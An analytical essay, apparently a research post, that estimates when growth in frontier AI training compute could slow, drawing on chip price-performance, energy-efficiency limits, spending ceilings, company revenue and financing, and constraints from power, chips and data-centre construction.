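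Chips with high-bandwidth memory cost more, and Del Sozzo and colleagues find that bandwidth per dollar has grown only 7.8% a year. At that rate, a tenfold improvement takes 31 years. The price-performance figures in the table all use theoretical speeds, apart from the Passmark check, so they will overstate how much cheaper training is getting if data movement becomes the main constraint.

Some companies design their own chips instead of buying GPUs. Epoch AI estimates that, at late-2025 prices, Google's TPU v6e gave 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's H100, compared with 4.4 times for Amazon's Trainium2 and 2.3 times for Nvidia's GB300. The TPU v6e therefore gave about 2.5 times as much as the GB300. Part of this gap comes from accounting, because Epoch AI prices Google's and Amazon's chips at what the companies pay their manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's prices include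 its large profit margin. Google does avoid paying that margin, but an outside customer might not save as much.

The newest shipments suggest that custom chips are still improving. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which supplies TPUs to Google, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. The number shipped rose 65% from the previous quarter, but their combined computing power doubled because Google was moving to more powerful versions.

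### Turning hardware gains into years

A one-off gain makes computation cheaper once, after which the cost of the largest run resumes its climb at the old speed. In the spending formula, a gain of F adds the logarithm of F divided by the yearly growth in cost, with both in orders of magnitude. If compute doubles every six months, the delays are:

| One-off gain | Years added if cost falls tenfold every 12 years | Every 7 years | Every 4 years |
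|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 8-fold | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 24-fold | 2.7 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| 130-fold | 4.1 | 4.6 | 6.0 |
| 1,000-fold | 5.8 | 6.5 | 8.5 |

The 24-fold and 130-fold rows are reconstructions, because Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla give the benefit of specialised hardware only in years. These gains correspond to their 3 years in the middle scenario and 6 in the bullish one. The thousandfold gain comes from Carey, who found that it would add only 3–4 years because he took compute to be doubling every 3.5 months.

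Moving from 32-bit arithmetic to 16-bit tensor cores gives an eightfold gain on average, which equals almost seven years of ordinary chip progress at Epoch AI's doubling time of 2.3 years. But it delays the ceiling by only about two years, because the compute used in the largest training run grows much faster than chips ordinarily improve.

A lasting increase in the rate at which chips get cheaper delays the slowdown by more when spending has further to climb, whereas a one-off gain adds the same delay whatever the ceiling. In the example where spending starts at $10 million and the ceiling is $200 billion, moving permanently from a tenfold price fall every 7 years to one every 4 delays the slowdown by 2.9 years, the same as a one-off gain of about 20-fold. If the ceiling were $2 trillion, the faster rate would add 3.5 years, while the 20-fold gain would still add 2.9.

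When a chip maker introduces 16-bit arithmetic in one generation, 8-bit in another and 4-bit in a third, the one-off gains are hard to tell apart from a steady trend on a chart. The apparent trend lasts only as long as there are more such changes to make.

### Counting the same gain twice

If a price series already consists of AI chips, adding extra years for specialised hardware may count the same progress twice, depending on what the series measures. AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) puts the time for GPU prices to fall tenfold at 17 years for 32-bit arithmetic, 10 years for 16-bit arithmetic, and 5 years for 16-bit operations that multiply and add in one step. The last figure is poorly supported. Epoch AI pointed out that a similar estimate, made by Asya Bergal in 2019, relied on nine data points. Still, the rate can clearly change a great deal depending on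 what counts as an operation.

Carey's slow rate and the rate from Epoch AI's study of 470 GPUs are both based on 32-bit arithmetic, so they mostly leave out gains from tensor cores and narrower formats. It is reasonable to add something to those rates for specialisation. Doing the same to the 16-bit series from Del Sozzo and colleagues would count those gains twice, because the series uses 32-bit speeds for older chips and switches to 16-bit speeds and then tensor-core speeds as they appear.

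Epoch AI's current series falls in between. It includes tensor cores, TPUs and Trainium2, but multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in the format, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as wide scores no higher. The only large gain left to add is from training with narrower numbers. If developers moved from 16 bits to 4 and got the full fourfold speedup, the 10.0 years calculated from Epoch AI's rate would become 11.4.

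Some gains from specialised chips can also be counted twice if the starting point already includes them. Carey took his $10 million from AlphaGo Zero, which ran on Google's specialised TPUs. *Arch2030* (2016), an agenda for research on computer architecture, claims that specialised hardware can be up to 10,000 times as energy-efficient as software on a general-purpose chip. Because that comparison is with general-purpose chips, it is no evidence for another 10,000-fold gain over today's AI chips, which are already highly specialised.

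The objection is serious if one updates the 2022 scenarios with the new rate. Over the middle scenario's 12 years, a tenfold fall in price every 7 years makes computation about 52 times cheaper, and the 24-fold gain brings the total to about 1,240, an average of 1.8x a year from all sources. The measured average since 2023 is 1.49x, and even the top of its interval is 1.66x. A forecaster who uses the 1.49x figure should therefore add about a year for narrower formats, not the full three. The bullish scenario requires 2.3x a year for 18 years, far above any measured rate in the table.

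### How much further chips can improve

The gains from using fewer bits per number must end fairly soon, since a number can't have less than one bit. Nvidia's newest chips already support 4-bit arithmetic. Halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed, so going from four bits to one would give only another fourfold gain, or about 1.3 years at the middle rate, even if a developer could train a good model that way. Del Sozzo and colleagues call continued improvements of this kind implausible, and for this reason criticise estimates of GPU progress that mix number formats.

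Chip makers might find other kinds of specialisation, but these too depend on transistors. The 2020 survey *Energy Efficient Computing Systems* summarises Fuchs and Wentzlaff's argument that designers will hit an "accelerator wall". Specialised designs gain speed by making better use of the available transistors, and a growing share of a chip's transistors must stay off to prevent overheating. Once the number of usable transistors stops growing, further redesigns bring smaller and smaller gains.

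Nvidia has postponed this problem partly by making its products bigger. Its chips had reached the largest size that manufacturing equipment can print in one piece, so Blackwell joins two of them. Its top data-centre GPU used 171 watts in 2007 and 1,100 in 2025, and prices for the top models rose 22.7% a year. This can continue for a while, but doubling both the silicon and the price does not improve price-performance.

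If specialisation stopped, chip prices stayed constant and only manufacturing improved, at Dally's 2.5x per decade, the run would reach $200 billion after 7.7 years. That is only eight months earlier than in the bearish scenario, which assumes faster progress.

Energy sets a harder limit. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) estimates that CMOS, the transistor technology in practically all current chips, can reach at most 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, about 200 times better than chips at the time. The estimate adds up the energy a chip needs for its main tasks, including moving signals along its wires, and is meant to be accurate within a factor of ten. Epoch AI found that the energy efficiency of AI chips doubles every three years, and at that rate the industry would reach the limit around 2046. The 16-bit efficiency of Nvidia's top GPUs has grown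 faster, at 55% a year, and would reach the limit around 2035, but much of that growth came from tensor cores and the move to 16 bits.

Electricity is a small part of the cost of computation today, so a limit on energy efficiency does not directly limit the price. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and draws about 700 watts. Running it for four years at ten cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $2,450 in electricity, which is a thirteenth of the combined cost of the chip and its power. Even if chips became free, computation could therefore get only 13 times cheaper unless it also used less energy.

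The limit, which assumes 4-bit numbers, is about 3,300 times the H100's 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule. If chips were free and reached that limit, computation would be around 44,000 times cheaper than on an H100. The middle scenario's 1,240-fold fall in cost is well below that maximum. It would require the energy per operation to fall at least 95-fold in 12 years. That is possible at the 55% rate but not at Epoch AI's slower rate, which gives only a 16-fold fall.

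The bullish scenario, to which Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla gave little weight, requires computation to become about 4 million times cheaper in 18 years. Even if chips were free and ran at the estimated limit of energy efficiency, the improvement would be about 90 times too small. If that limit were ten times higher than estimated, the scenario would still require far cheaper electricity or a replacement for CMOS.

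## How high the spending ceiling is

In 2018, Carey started from a training run costing $10 million and put the spending ceiling at $20 billion for a company and $200 billion for a government. Updating these ceilings requires care because people use "AI spending" for four very different amounts.

### Four kinds of spending

Epoch AI calculates the amortised cost of a training run by adding the cost of electricity to the depreciation of chips, servers and networking equipment during the final run. By this method, Grok 4 cost $490 million. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports about $500 million for all the final runs behind the models OpenAI developed in 2024. In July 2026, Poleg's chart of Epoch AI's estimates still put the most expensive run in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4. Developers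 publish little about their newest models, so the true maximum may be higher. Estimates based on cloud rental prices are about twice as high on average.

Somebody has to pay the capital cost of a cluster before a training run can start. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts that cost at $38 billion for a typical one-gigawatt data centre, with operating costs of another $0.9 billion a year. A 100-day run on hardware that lasts four years uses up about a fifteenth of the hardware's value, so a $20 billion run would need almost $300 billion of hardware.

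A company's yearly compute spending covers experiments and serving customers as well as final training runs. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of about $40 billion. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's compute spending is growing 4x a year, compared with 3x for OpenAI. Final runs take a small share of such budgets. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, only a tenth of it on final runs. Denain and Wu found shares of 12% and 23% at two smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax.

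Capital expenditure across the industry is far larger. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) adds up the latest 2026 plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft and gets $720–740 billion. The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Much of the hardware they buy serves cloud customers or selects ads and posts, and is never used to train a frontier model.

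Carey's ceiling for a government was 1% of US GDP on a single training run. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that AI capital expenditure will approach $1 trillion in 2026, about 3% of US GDP, so 1% is now roughly $330 billion. The four companies alone plan to invest about 2.2% of GDP, over twice Carey's ceiling, but a single $500 million training run costs only about 0.0015% of GDP.

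The ceiling argument is about the amortised cost of one run, so the starting cost and the ceiling must both be measured that way. A $500 million run is more than four years from the $200 billion ceiling. Using Anthropic's $40 billion as the starting cost would wrongly put the ceiling 15 months away.

The larger amounts are still evidence about the ceiling, because a company can't spend more on one run than on all its computing, and it can't use a cluster that nobody will finance. If a developer had no use for the cluster afterwards, it would have to charge the whole purchase to one model, and spending would reach every ceiling about two years sooner.

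### The calculation for 2026

Suppose the largest run cost $500 million at the start of 2026, and that each year training compute grows 5x and price-performance grows 1.37x. The 1.37x figure is close to the longer-term rate for AI chips and a little slower than the 1.49x Epoch AI has measured since 2023.

The cost of the largest run then grows about 3.65x a year, reaching $20 billion in late 2028 and $200 billion in the second half of 2030. The table applies the same formula to other ceilings and rates of cost growth.

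| Ceiling for one run | Years from start of 2026, cost growing 2.4x a year | 3.36x | 3.65x | 5x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion (Carey, company) | 4.2 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| $50 billion (OpenAI's expected compute spending in 2026) | 5.3 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| $200 billion (Carey, government) | 6.8 | 4.9 | 4.6 | 3.7 |
| $330 billion (1% of US GDP now) | 7.4 | 5.4 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| $2 trillion | 9.5 | 6.9 | 6.4 | 5.2 |

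These are new calculations, not published forecasts. The 3.36x column uses the faster chip progress of 1.49x a year. The 2.4x column uses the cost growth Epoch AI found in 2024 across 45 frontier models. The 5x column assumes that nothing gets cheaper, which is too pessimistic. But Epoch AI finds that GPUs account for only about half the cost of a run, and the other hardware and the energy may not get cheaper as quickly as the chips.

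At 3.65x growth a year, a tenfold error in the ceiling moves the date by only 1.8 years. Using the older growth rate of 2.4x makes the date for a $200 billion ceiling 2.2 years later. If the largest run really cost $1 billion at the start of 2026, every date in the 3.65x column comes about six months sooner. Even a ceiling equal to US GDP would be reached by mid-2034.

All of these dates assume a fixed spending ceiling, but company budgets have not stayed fixed. Suppose instead that a company will spend up to a fixed share of its yearly compute budget on one run, and that this budget starts at $50 billion. The table shows how long the cost of a run, growing 3.65x a year, takes to reach that share.

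| Yearly growth of the compute budget | Years until the run takes a tenth of the budget | Years until it takes the whole budget |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| 1.7x (capital expenditure of the largest technology companies) | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| 3x (OpenAI's compute spending) | 11.7 | 23.5 |
| 4x (Anthropic's compute spending) | never | never |

The bottom rows show that the reversion date depends much more on how long budgets keep growing at their present pace than on how large they are today. These rows are not predictions, because no budget can triple every year for 23 years.

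### Revenue

Revenue is the most durable source of that growth. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) tracks the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, or recent revenue extrapolated to a full year. It was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. It grew 3.1x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at a rate of 7.5x a year so far in 2026. The totals are somewhat inflated because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

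You and Bye give two possible explanations for the acceleration. It may be a temporary jump that came when AI coding agents became good enough for many people to pay for, much as ChatGPT and GPT-4 raised OpenAI's revenue more than tenfold in 2023 before growth fell to 3x the next year. Or each improvement in the models may open up new uses, so that revenue keeps climbing for as long as the models improve. They don't choose between the two, but they note that revenue growing 3x a year would match the present world economy in about six years, so either growth slows before then or AI will have reshaped the economy.

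Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47% in the third, when revenue reached $17 billion, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Price cuts and discounts reduced the increase by about $600 million. The company also returned to an operating loss, of $567 million, which it attributed mainly to expensive compute bought under short-term contracts.

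Growth of 47% a quarter is still about 4.6x a year, faster than the 3.65x at which the cost of the largest run would grow. If Anthropic's revenue growth slowed a little more, to below 38% a quarter, run costs would start to outgrow revenue. The trend could still continue for several years, because a $500 million run is less than 1% of the company's annualised revenue and runs could take a larger share.

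### Borrowing, shares and public money

Companies have to pay for clusters years before the revenue arrives, so they also depend on lenders and shareholders. For example, Anthropic announced a $50 billion investment in US computing infrastructure in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identified nearly $50 billion of debt funding the project.

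About $34.5 billion of it is for chips. A company created for the purpose borrows the money, buys more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the lenders, who can claim the equipment if the payments stop. Broadcom, which profits from selling TPUs, has agreed to cover part of any loss on $30 billion of the debt. Most of the guaranteed debt pays 5.75% interest. The other $4.5 billion has no guarantee and would be repaid last, and lenders wanted 8.5% interest on it.

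Another $15.2 billion is for building five data centres. Fluidstack will rent them and lease their capacity to Anthropic, and Google has promised to step in if Fluidstack stops paying rent. In both arrangements, outside investors supply the cash while a large supplier takes on some of the risk.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. The evidence is fairly strong for the next year or two, since lenders agreed to much of the financing before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply, but it is weaker for a much larger project. Only 13% of the chip debt had no guarantee, so most of the lending depended on Broadcom's credit as well as Anthropic's. Broadcom and its partners hope to finance more than 20 gigawatts through 2028. At the price of the first deal, the chips for 20 gigawatts would cost up to $690 billion, and guarantors can back only a limited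 amount of debt.

Some people in the industry already see money as the main problem. The Information, a technology news site, describes capital as the primary bottleneck in an article on a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. These companies rent out AI chips and must raise money to buy them. They know the lending market well, but they also have an interest in attracting capital to it. A leading laboratory whose suppliers will guarantee its debts may not face the same difficulties.

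Anthropic has since raised far more by selling shares. Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, reports that the company priced its November IPO above the expected range, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, from Hindustan Times, reports that the sale raised about $79.4 billion and that the shares rose more than 34% on the first day. The proceeds would pay for two years of compute at the third-quarter rate, or about one year if compute spending keeps growing 4x a year.

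Governments could keep increasing spending after private investors stopped, but this would not add much time. If spending grows 3.65x a year, going from a $20 billion company ceiling to 1% of today's US GDP adds just over two years. An effort on the scale of a peak Apollo year, which Lohn and Musser put at $450 billion, would add another three months.

### If returns disappoint

A company may spend much less than it can afford if it expects too little from the next training run. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the hundreds of billions of dollars in announced data-centre investment as a bet that computing power will remain important. That investment could fail to pay off even if larger models keep getting better, because the company that pays for a discovery may not keep the profit from it.

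Denain and Wu explain one way this could happen. Most research compute goes into finding out what works, so a rival that learns the answer from published papers, rumours or the leading model's outputs can get similar results for a fraction of the cost. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude for this purpose. MiniMax also spent a larger share of its research compute on final runs than OpenAI did, as one would expect if it could skip some of the exploration. But Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

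Investors showed some doubt on 29 October 2026, when Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft lost a combined $900 billion in market value after reporting third-quarter results, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). All but Microsoft had spent more cash than they took in. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the *Financial Times*, puts the other three companies' combined free cash flow at minus $45.2 billion, compared with plus $36.4 billion a year earlier. With Microsoft's plus $18.6 billion included, the total for the four was minus $26.6 billion.

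The companies can cover that gap, but further increases in capital expenditure will now depend on outside investors as well as on the companies' own profits. Alphabet, Google's parent, plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares, and Meta is seeking $95 billion. Investors who disliked the October results could refuse, or ask for terms that make the next data centre unattractive.

The fall in share prices is only weak evidence that they will. Alphabet's shares fell partly because its search business grew more slowly, while revenue rose 103% at Google Cloud and 39% at Amazon's cloud business. Spending plans hardly changed. Fitzgerald finds that the four companies' total for 2026 fell from $720–745 billion in July to $720–740 billion in October, and that Microsoft cut $5 billion because its suppliers delivered late. Three weeks after the sell-off, investors paid more than the expected range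 for Anthropic's shares.

A real loss of confidence would be harder to reverse than a bad week on the stock market. Nolan reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on compute and infrastructure. If revenue fell short, the company would still owe much of that money, and lenders would have reason to charge other developers more to borrow.

### When the shares stop rising

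For now, the cost of the largest training run can grow faster than the industry's total spending, because the run uses a small part of one company's compute, and even the leading companies use a small part of the world's. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. If their share started at 20% and their compute grew 4x a year while the world's grew 3x, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% in five.

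After that, they could keep growing 4x a year only if the whole industry more than doubled its capital expenditure every year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically. Carey attached the same condition to a trend lasting much beyond a decade.

Without such a change, training compute would eventually grow each year by the growth factor of capital expenditure multiplied by that of price-performance. Capital expenditure at the largest technology companies has been growing about 1.7x a year. Training compute would therefore grow 2.3x a year if price-performance grows 1.37x, and 2.5x if it grows 1.49x. Epoch AI finds that new computing capacity worldwide is also growing 2.5x a year.

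Both rates are only a little above 2.1x a year, the threshold below which growth counts as a reversion. If capital expenditure growth slowed to 1.4x a year and price-performance grew 1.37x, training compute would grow 1.9x a year. A reversion could therefore happen while investment was still rising 40% a year, even if no company or government had reached the limit of what it could pay.

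## Limits that could bind before money does

Even a developer with plenty of money needs time, electricity, chips and data to train a larger model, and developers or governments may decide to hold back the largest runs. Any of these limits could slow the growth of training compute before its cost reaches a spending ceiling. The slowdown would count as a reversion only if it pushed the doubling time past 11 months, which would mean cutting growth from 5x a year to about 2.1x.

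### How long a run can last

Part of the growth in training compute comes from longer training runs. Epoch AI looked at 38 language models released since 2020, all among the five largest of their time, and found that training time grew 1.4x a year, with a 90% interval of 1.3x to 1.5x. This lengthening has to stop fairly soon, because a developer who trains for too long ends up with a model built on outdated chips and algorithms.

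Suppose a developer has to release a model on a fixed date and starts training L years earlier, with the best technology then available. A longer run has more time to compute but starts with older technology. If technology improves at a continuous rate g, the run's effective compute is proportional to L × e^(−gL), which is greatest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI's median estimates are that algorithms become 3x as efficient each year and that price-performance grows 1.35x a year. On those estimates, g is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or 1.40, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

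Epoch AI's own model gives the same 8.6 months, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2. If training times keep growing at their current rate, they will reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Most of the uncertainty is about how fast algorithms will improve. If they improved only 2x a year, the formula would give 12 months, and if they improved 6x a year, it would give less than six months.

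A limit on the length of training runs would slow the fast growth of training compute but not end it. Without the 1.4x a year that comes from longer runs, growth of 5x a year falls to about 3.6x, and training compute doubles every 6.5 months. Epoch AI also estimates that longer runs have supplied about a third of all growth since 2018, whereas 1.4x is only about a fifth of 5x on a logarithmic scale. If the share is a third, growth falls to 2.9x a year, a doubling time of just under eight months.

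Developers could also make up the difference by using more chips, either in bigger clusters or in several at once. This would not raise the amortised cost of a run, because each chip would spend less of its life on it, but developers would have to invest more beforehand. With price-performance growing 1.37x a year, the value of the hardware behind the largest run would have to grow 3.65x a year, instead of 2.6x, to stay on the trend. Every limit on building clusters would therefore become more pressing if runs stopped getting longer.

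### Longer waits for bigger clusters

Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI in September 2025, argued that the time it takes to build clusters will slow the growth of compute. Nobody knows how much a thousandfold larger investment would earn, so Edelman and Ho expect investors to scale up in steps, perhaps tenfold at a time, checking what each step earns before paying for the next. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief.

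How often investors learn something depends on the lead time, the time between planning an investment and deploying a model that uses it. Edelman and Ho estimate that it grows with the size of the investment:

| Company's investment in compute | What it requires | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | About zero |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
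| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Significantly upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new cutting-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |

Lead times slow growth only if they get longer as a company gets bigger. A company that always had to wait two years would run two years behind but could grow just as fast. Edelman and Ho's best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait. They apply this to OpenAI, which they thought had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2x a year. At that rate, OpenAI's cluster would be worth $1 trillion by about 2030, but Edelman and Ho expect the growing waits to push the date back some five years, to about 2035.

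The rule gives 2035 only if the delay is read as accumulating, so that each year's worth of growth takes one year plus all the lead time added so far. Growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion at 2.2x a year takes 5.3 years, which leads to the start of 2031. The increase is 1.8 orders of magnitude, so lead times become 1.8 years longer. Adding those years once gives late 2032. If the delay accumulates, the added lead time averages 0.9 years over the 5.3 years of growth, so the total delay is 4.9 years and the date is late 2035.

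Edelman and Ho say that the delays accumulate. This is a much stronger assumption than that one cluster takes 1.8 years longer to build, because it means that investors go through the extra wait repeatedly. A company that ordered its next cluster while still building the last one would avoid much of the delay.

The paper is also inconsistent about the size of the effect. It starts with a rule that lead times grow by about a year per tenfold increase, but near the end it says they might grow by "4 months instead of 8 months". Its table fits the one-year figure better, since going from a typical purchase of chips to a new factory adds about 1.2 years per tenfold increase. With eight months and accumulating delays, the trillion-dollar cluster arrives in spring 2034, and with four months it arrives in the second half of 2032.

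These figures are all in dollars. If price-performance grows 1.37x a year, OpenAI's compute stock, measured in operations per second, initially grows 3.0x a year. Under the one-year rule with accumulating delays, that growth would drop below 2.1x around the start of 2029, when the company would own about $100 billion of hardware. Lead times alone could therefore push the growth of a company's compute stock below the dividing line.

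Training compute would follow later. Edelman and Ho thought developers could keep increasing it 5x a year for another one or two years by giving training a larger share of their compute. There may be more room for this than they suggest, because final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. If the compute stock grew 2.1x a year and training compute grew 5x, the share would take almost two years to rise from a tenth to a half.

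So far, developers have not slowed down as the rule predicts. OpenAI's compute spending has grown about 3x a year, faster than the 2.2x that Edelman and Ho started from. They listed Meta's Hyperion data centre as a project that would take until late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI now expects it to become the world's largest by January 2028. In November 2025, Epoch AI (2025) found that companies can build gigawatt-scale data centres in two years or less, which matches the short end of the table. xAI built its first Colossus cluster in 122 days.

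Anthropic's $895 billion of spending commitments suggest that a leading developer need not wait for the returns on one cluster before ordering the next. But one good year does not refute the argument that developers must wait, since revenue also grew unusually fast in 2026 and gave investors the evidence they were waiting for.

### What supplies allow by 2030

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (2024) estimated how large a training run could be by the end of the decade, given limits on electricity, chips, data and latency (the delay in passing results between chips). It concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible, enough for training compute to keep growing 4x a year, and that electricity would be the first limit to bind, followed by chips.

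The study did not look for a reversion, but its ranges can be converted into growth rates. The last column of the table gives the average yearly growth that each range allows between Grok 4, in July 2025, and the end of 2030. The largest training run would have to grow only 64-fold over those five and a half years, to about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, to average the rate at the dividing line.

| Limit | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) | Growth per year from Grok 4 |
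|---|---|---|
| Electricity, one campus | 1 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ | 1.7x to 3.2x |
| Electricity, linked US data centres | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 2.0x to 4.5x |
| Chips | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 2.6x to 5.4x |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 2.4x to 10.5x |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² | 4.9x to 9.3x |

Growth in training compute would slow to Moore's-law rates by 2030 only at the bottom of the two electricity ranges. Even if the study's main estimate of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP were a hard maximum, training compute would have grown 3.0x a year, doubling every 7.6 months.

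### Electricity

The study's estimate of power demand starts from Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model whose training required 27 megawatts for 16,000 chips. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected chips to become 4x as energy-efficient by 2030, 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last 3x as long. Together, these changes would reduce the power needed 24-fold, so the run would draw about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or 6 gigawatts. All US data centres together consumed a little over 20 gigawatts at the time.

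Even with enough money, developers cannot always connect new power plants to the grid quickly. Transmission lines take about ten years to complete, recent plants waited five years on average for a grid connection, and transformers can take two years to arrive. Developers usually work around these delays by generating electricity on site, with gas and solar plants that they can build in under two years. Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers* reports that xAI's Colossus relied on mobile generators because the local grid could not supply enough power. Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 the infrastructure to power a training run's chips would cost about 40% as much as the chips, which is expensive but not prohibitive.

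Developers can also split a run between sites, as Google reportedly did when it trained Gemini Ultra in several data centres. The distance between sites seems manageable. Epoch AI considered a fibre loop of 11,000 kilometres connecting data centres across the United States. Synchronising the sites after each model update would take 110 milliseconds, which allows 240 million updates in 300 days. At the batch size people believe OpenAI used for GPT-4, that is enough for a run of 6 × 10³¹ FLOP.

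Supply has grown faster than the study assumed. Its central projection was that US AI data centres would grow from 3 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to about 30 in 2030, or 47% a year. If power grew at that rate and chips became 1.28x as energy-efficient each year, the compute of a training run that used a fixed share of the power for a fixed time could grow only 1.9x a year, which would be a reversion. But by July 2026, AI computing drew tens of gigawatts worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The figures cover different areas, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it.

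The power capacity of the largest single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or 2.3x a year. If efficiency keeps improving at the same rate and runs stop getting longer, that supports growth of 2.9x a year in training compute. Power limits alone would cause a reversion only if growth in the power available to the largest run fell to about 1.65x a year. Grid delays could conceivably cause such a fall around 2030, but there has been no sign of it so far.

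### Chips and memory

The 2024 study found that the main constraints on chip production were packaging and high-bandwidth memory. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, has to package each processor together with its memory, and its capacity to do so had recently grown 30–100% a year. An analyst firm expected production of high-bandwidth memory to grow 45% a year. Wafers were plentiful, since the two million H100s projected for 2024 would use only about 5% of the capacity of one of TSMC's advanced production lines.

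Epoch AI calculated that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need almost 20 million chips as powerful as the H100. A single company might get a fifth of the world's supply, so the industry would have to provide about 100 million in total. Epoch AI's median projection was that 100 million would be available for one company's training run, about five times as many as this run would need.

Memory still looks like a constraint in 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components. Its share may have grown because memory is scarce or because newer chips carry more of it. Training also competes with paying customers for chips. Epoch AI warned in May 2026 of a possible "compute crunch" because demand for running finished models seemed to be growing much faster than capacity.

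A chip shortage would not immediately limit the largest training run, because one run uses a small share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025, estimates that a frontier run occupies about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing capacity, and expects that capacity to grow 2.3x a year. If training compute grows 5x a year, the run's share would reach a quarter in late 2030 if runs keep getting longer, or in late 2028 if they stop. A company would find it hard to go much higher while rivals and customers wanted chips too. From then on, a reversion would require only a small further slowdown in the growth of world capacity, from 2.3x a year to below 2.1x.

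### The data centres under construction

Plans for new data centres are more direct evidence about the next two years. Epoch AI measures sites in H100 equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power. By this measure, the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3x a year. Multiplying this by the 1.4x a year from longer training runs gives 4.6x a year, close to the measured growth in training compute.

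The planned records for the largest site grow more slowly, from 1.1 million H100 equivalents at SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in July 2026 to 3.7 million at Hyperion in January 2028, a doubling time of about ten months. If runs also stopped getting longer, training compute on the largest site would grow only 2.2x a year, a borderline reversion that neither limit would cause alone.

But the result depends heavily on the starting point. Colossus 2 was a large jump, and starting instead from the record of 760,000 set in May 2026 gives a doubling time of about eight months. Over the whole period from August 2024 to January 2028, the doubling time is still just over seven months. Companies may also finish sites not yet on the list by January 2028.

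The planned sites would be large enough to keep training compute near the trend. Colossus 2 could train a model with about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days if its chips ran at 40% of their rated speed. Growth of 5x a year from Grok 4 would reach that amount in the autumn of 2026. Hyperion could supply 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, which the trend would reach about five months before the site is due. In 8.6 months it could supply 3.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which would be on the trend. Developers may not use a whole site for one training run, but limits on construction do not make a reversion before 2028 likely.

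### Nesov's slowdown after 2028

Vladimir Nesov argues for a much sharper slowdown in *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 post. He estimates that the computing power of the largest training systems grew 3.55x a year between 2022 and 2026, while their price grew 2.35x a year. He puts the price at $4–5 billion for 2024 systems and $22–28 billion for 2026 systems. At that pace, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which he finds barely plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he doesn't expect anyone to pay unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success.

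Nesov argues that once spending stops rising, training compute will grow only as fast as price-performance improves, which is 1.4x a year. Compute would then double every 25 months, even more slowly than before 2010. After growing 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, it would take until about 2050 to grow that much again.

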